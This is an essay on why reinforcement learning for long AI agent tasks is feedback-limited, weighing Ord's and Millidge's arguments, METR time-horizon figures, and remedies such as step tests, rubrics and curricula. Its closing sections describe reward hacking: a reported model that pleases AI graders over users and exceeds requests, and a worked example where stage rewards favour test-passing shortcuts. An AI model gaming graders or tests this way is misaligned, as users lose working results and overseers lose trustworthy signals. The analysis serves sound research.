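If every attempt takes 8 hours and each update has to wait for the attempts before it, a year (8,760 hours) allows 1,095 updates. At this pace, the 3,000 steps of NVIDIA's ProRL v2 training would take 2.7 years. Month-long projects would allow only 12 updates a year. Weekly rounds of human ratings impose a similar limit, but here even an instant, free checker wouldn't help, because the agent's own work takes up the time.

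Running many attempts in parallel improves each update. At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts contain ten successes on average. Random error in the update shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so 100 times as many attempts cut it to a tenth. But only 1,095 updates still fit in the year, and an agent can't build on a discovery until the attempt that produced it ends.

Waiting for the slowest attempt also wastes computing time. If a typical attempt takes four hours and the slowest takes eight, a typical machine stands idle half the time.

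### Training on outdated attempts

*Asynchronous training* removes the waiting. Each machine starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes the last one, using the latest version of the model, and the training program updates the model whenever enough attempts have come in.

Suppose 1,000 agents work on 8-hour tasks with staggered start times. About 125 attempts then finish every hour. If each update uses 100 attempts, the model is updated every 48 minutes, or almost 11,000 times a year. The agents complete no more attempts than they would if they all started together, but every 8 hours the model improves in ten small steps instead of one large one, and no machine waits for another.

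The drawback is that the model is updated ten times while an agent works on a task, so the verdict applies to a version that is ten updates old. In general, this lag equals the number of attempts in progress divided by the number used per update, so adding machines makes it longer unless the batches grow too. Each verdict also still takes 8 hours, so a behaviour that first appears on Monday morning gets its first result on Monday afternoon, however many updates happen in between.

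In theory, a correction removes the resulting bias. The training program multiplies each attempt's contribution by

π_new(attempt) / π_old(attempt)

which is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. This is known as *importance sampling*. The ratio is a product with one factor for every token. If each token in a 10,000-token attempt has become just 0.1% likelier, the attempt as a whole has become about 22,000 times likelier, and it drowns out the rest of the batch. In an attempt of a million tokens, differences of 0.001% are enough.

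In a July 2026 essay, Beren Millidge describes how developers limit the damage by capping extreme ratios or dropping the tokens that cause them, which brings back some of the bias. He reports that reinforcement learning for language models is extremely sensitive to outdated attempts. Even tiny numerical differences between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model can make training collapse.

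Older agents learned much better from stored experience, as PEBBLE's simulated robots did. Millidge suggests that a slightly wrong update does little harm to a network starting from random parameters, whereas a pretrained model is already finely tuned, so most changes in a wrong direction make it worse. He labels the whole essay speculative, and this explanation is hard to test. The algorithms also differ, since PEBBLE's was off-policy.

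### Ord's case that the gains become too expensive

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that making up for the shortage of information takes a lot of computing power. He compares two ways of using more computing power on a reasoning model: training the model longer by reinforcement learning, or letting it write more tokens per problem when people use it.

In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, using 100 times as many tokens per problem raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training. A later chart, which also covers o1's successor o3, fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in training.

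Developers could make such increases because they had started with very little computation for reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 multiplied that computation by ten but raised the total for training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once a company uses as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the next one by almost ten. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further growth in reinforcement learning required large increases in total computation.

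His evidence comes mostly from one company and one kind of mathematics test. Low information per token also can't by itself explain why the curve is so flat, because a constantly low rate would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor. Longer attempts could explain part of the flatness. If attempts get longer in proportion to the number already made, total computation grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many attempts.

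Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded so far because it makes models very good at the tasks in training, though it teaches them little else. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected. He therefore expects progress on chosen benchmarks to become a weaker sign of progress on other tasks.

### Millidge's case that a few bits are enough

Millidge used to agree with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with the results. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and sometimes ten updates produce a strong gain. If each attempt takes 8 hours, ten updates take just over three days.

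His best argument concerns models that imitate their own successful attempts. Imitation gives feedback on every token, so it should easily beat a policy gradient if bits per token were what mattered, but in practice it does worse. It also levelled off earlier than GRPO on Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial grammar.

Millidge concludes that the content of the bits matters. Most of the feedback in pretraining concerns details of wording that have little to do with completing a task, so it is noise for that purpose, while the single bit at the end of an attempt concerns exactly what the developer wants.

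This works only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 strategies that a model already uses occasionally takes about 10 bits of information. In the ideal case, that requires 10 verdicts if the model succeeds 50% of the time, or about 870 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Learning a language takes far more information. Ord estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, at roughly 3 bits each. At one bit per 8-hour attempt, getting the same amount of information would take 27 billion years of agent time.

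Millidge agrees with Patel that pretraining must first bring the success rate up to a useful level. Ordinary internet text contains few examples of an agent working through a long task, so developers add *mid-training*, a further stage of pretraining on data resembling the later tasks. Millidge says that reinforcement learning for language models mostly avoids exploration in this way, and that the exploration problem is far from solved. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki similarly lists reinforcement learning among the techniques for drawing out abilities that a pretrained model already has.

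Millidge's claim that the one bit is "all signal" goes too far for long tasks. He notes himself that attempts often fail for silly reasons, such as one incorrect use of a tool. If that happens in the eighth hour, training discourages seven hours of good work along with the mistake. More attempts average out such accidents, but each takes another eight hours of computation.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Ord and Patel calculate how much compute it takes to get one bit of information, and Millidge argues that a well-prepared model needs few bits. Which point matters more for a given task depends on how often the starting model succeeds.

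### What agents could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

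*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

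*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had estimated about the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. No sign of a slowdown had appeared by November.

That counts against the idea that rare and late feedback puts long tasks out of reach. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because other things improved besides reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published how well its models predict text, which measures pretraining alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining again improved substantially. Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive by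 raising the initial success rate.

Results on tasks from real work are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. The company warned that part of the increase may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

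If OpenAI trained on tasks like the longer ones, each pass/fail verdict could have provided 0.56 bits of information in March and 0.93 in October. At such success rates, rare feedback is no longer the main difficulty, but each verdict still takes as long to arrive as before.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the longest tasks an agent can complete with 80% success take about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, and a specialist would finish it sooner.

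Agents do worst on tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its research, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Ord predicted this unevenness, but Patel and Millidge also expect reinforcement learning to produce uneven abilities, so it doesn't favour one account over another.

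### Judging intermediate steps

Suppose an 8-hour task has eight one-hour stages, and the agent gets each stage right half the time. It completes the whole task in 1 of 256 attempts, so a pass-or-fail verdict at the end provides an average of at most 0.037 bits of information.

If a test follows every stage and a failure ends the attempt, the average attempt lasts two hours and provides two bits of information, or about 1 bit per hour, compared with 0.005 for the single verdict. The tests address both problems because results arrive sooner and differ more often. But somebody has to divide the task into stages and write eight reliable tests.

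When no such tests exist, a second network can predict how an unfinished attempt will end, as in Physical Intelligence's robot training. Alternatively, a *process reward model* can judge whether each step of the reasoning looks sound. Patel notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trouble making such methods work for its R1 model. If no attempt has ever succeeded, predictions learned from the results are the same for every step, like the step scores on Prakash and Buvanesh's star graphs.

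Another approach requires fewer resources. It keeps the single verdict but weights the tokens more sensibly. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight, so a comma counts as much as a turning point in the argument. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes FIPO, a method that gives more weight to tokens that strongly influence what the model writes afterwards.

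On a model with 32 billion parameters, FIPO scored 56% on AIME 2024 and 43% on AIME 2025, compared with 50% and 38% for a popular variant of GRPO. The model's reasoning grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000 as it began to check its answers with a second method. FIPO has to ignore tokens on which the model has drifted too far between updates. Without this filter, training broke down after about 70 steps. The Qwen team tested FIPO only on mathematics. FIPO adds no information to the verdict, so it can't help when every attempt fails.

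### Written scoring rubrics

Some work has no stages that a program can test. A person or an AI model can instead grade it with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, marking each one separately. For a research report, the criteria might be that the code runs, the data fit the question and the conclusion follows from the results.

Ten yes-or-no criteria can provide up to 10 bits, if they are independent and the agent meets each of them half the time. But most training algorithms need a single number, and adding up the marks keeps only about 2.7 bits, because a total of 6, for example, doesn't show which six criteria the agent met. Similarly, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but Ord thinks a model could probably use only a few of them.

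On METR's evaluation-design task, a graded scale captured progress that a pass/fail reward would have missed. No model produced a result the staff could use, so a pass/fail reward would have been zero throughout. On METR's finer scale, Faisal reports, all models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 now reached "borderline above the bar". A training procedure could learn from that difference. However, METR used the scale to measure models, and its staff would take far too long to mark thousands of training attempts this carefully. An AI grader would be faster, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of METR's tasks.

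### Making tasks longer step by step

A *curriculum* starts with tasks the model can sometimes solve and makes them harder as it improves. Patel argues that curricula matter far more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because only tasks of medium difficulty produce informative verdicts.

The agent that gets each hour of work right half the time could begin with one-hour tasks. Once it succeeds at 71% of those, it will succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. It then trains on two-hour tasks until it reaches 71%, moves on to four-hour tasks, and finally to eight-hour tasks. At the start of each stage, a verdict provides a full bit of information. If every stage before the last takes 200 updates, the agent reaches the eight-hour tasks after 1,400 hours, or 58 days. If it spent those 58 days on eight-hour tasks from the start, it would get 175 updates,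 at 0.037 bits per attempt.

The calculation assumes that a long task is a chain of short ones. An agent on a long task also has to plan ahead, keep track of what it has done and notice mistakes from hours ago, and one-hour tasks give it little practice at these skills. Prakash and Buvanesh's star graphs show that training on easy tasks can teach habits that fail on the hard one.

Short tasks also provide little information once the agent is good at them. To complete 8-hour tasks 92% of the time, it has to complete each hour of work correctly 99% of the time, and at that level the verdict on a one-hour task provides only 0.08 bits of information. Ord mentions this as a difficulty for anyone who needs very reliable agents.

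### When intermediate rewards favour the wrong thing

An agent can learn to please whoever judges its steps without getting better at the task. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, and that it often does more than the user asked. This is one commentator's impression of the finished model, and it does not show which part of training caused the behaviour.

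Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a test at each of eight stages, and 4 more if the finished program works. One strategy takes shortcuts that pass the first seven tests but make the program fail in the end, so it earns 7 points. A more careful strategy earns all 12 points half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 6. Training therefore favours the shortcuts, even though they never produce a working program.

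Potential-based rewards, as for the bicycle, would prevent this. The agent still gets a point whenever it passes a stage, but loses all these points at the end of the attempt. The shortcuts then earn 0 points in total and the careful strategy an average of 2. In group-based training, however, GRPO usually scores an attempt by its total reward. The stage points cancel out of that total, so the agent learns only from the final verdict. The stage points can speed up learning only if the algorithm credits each step separately.
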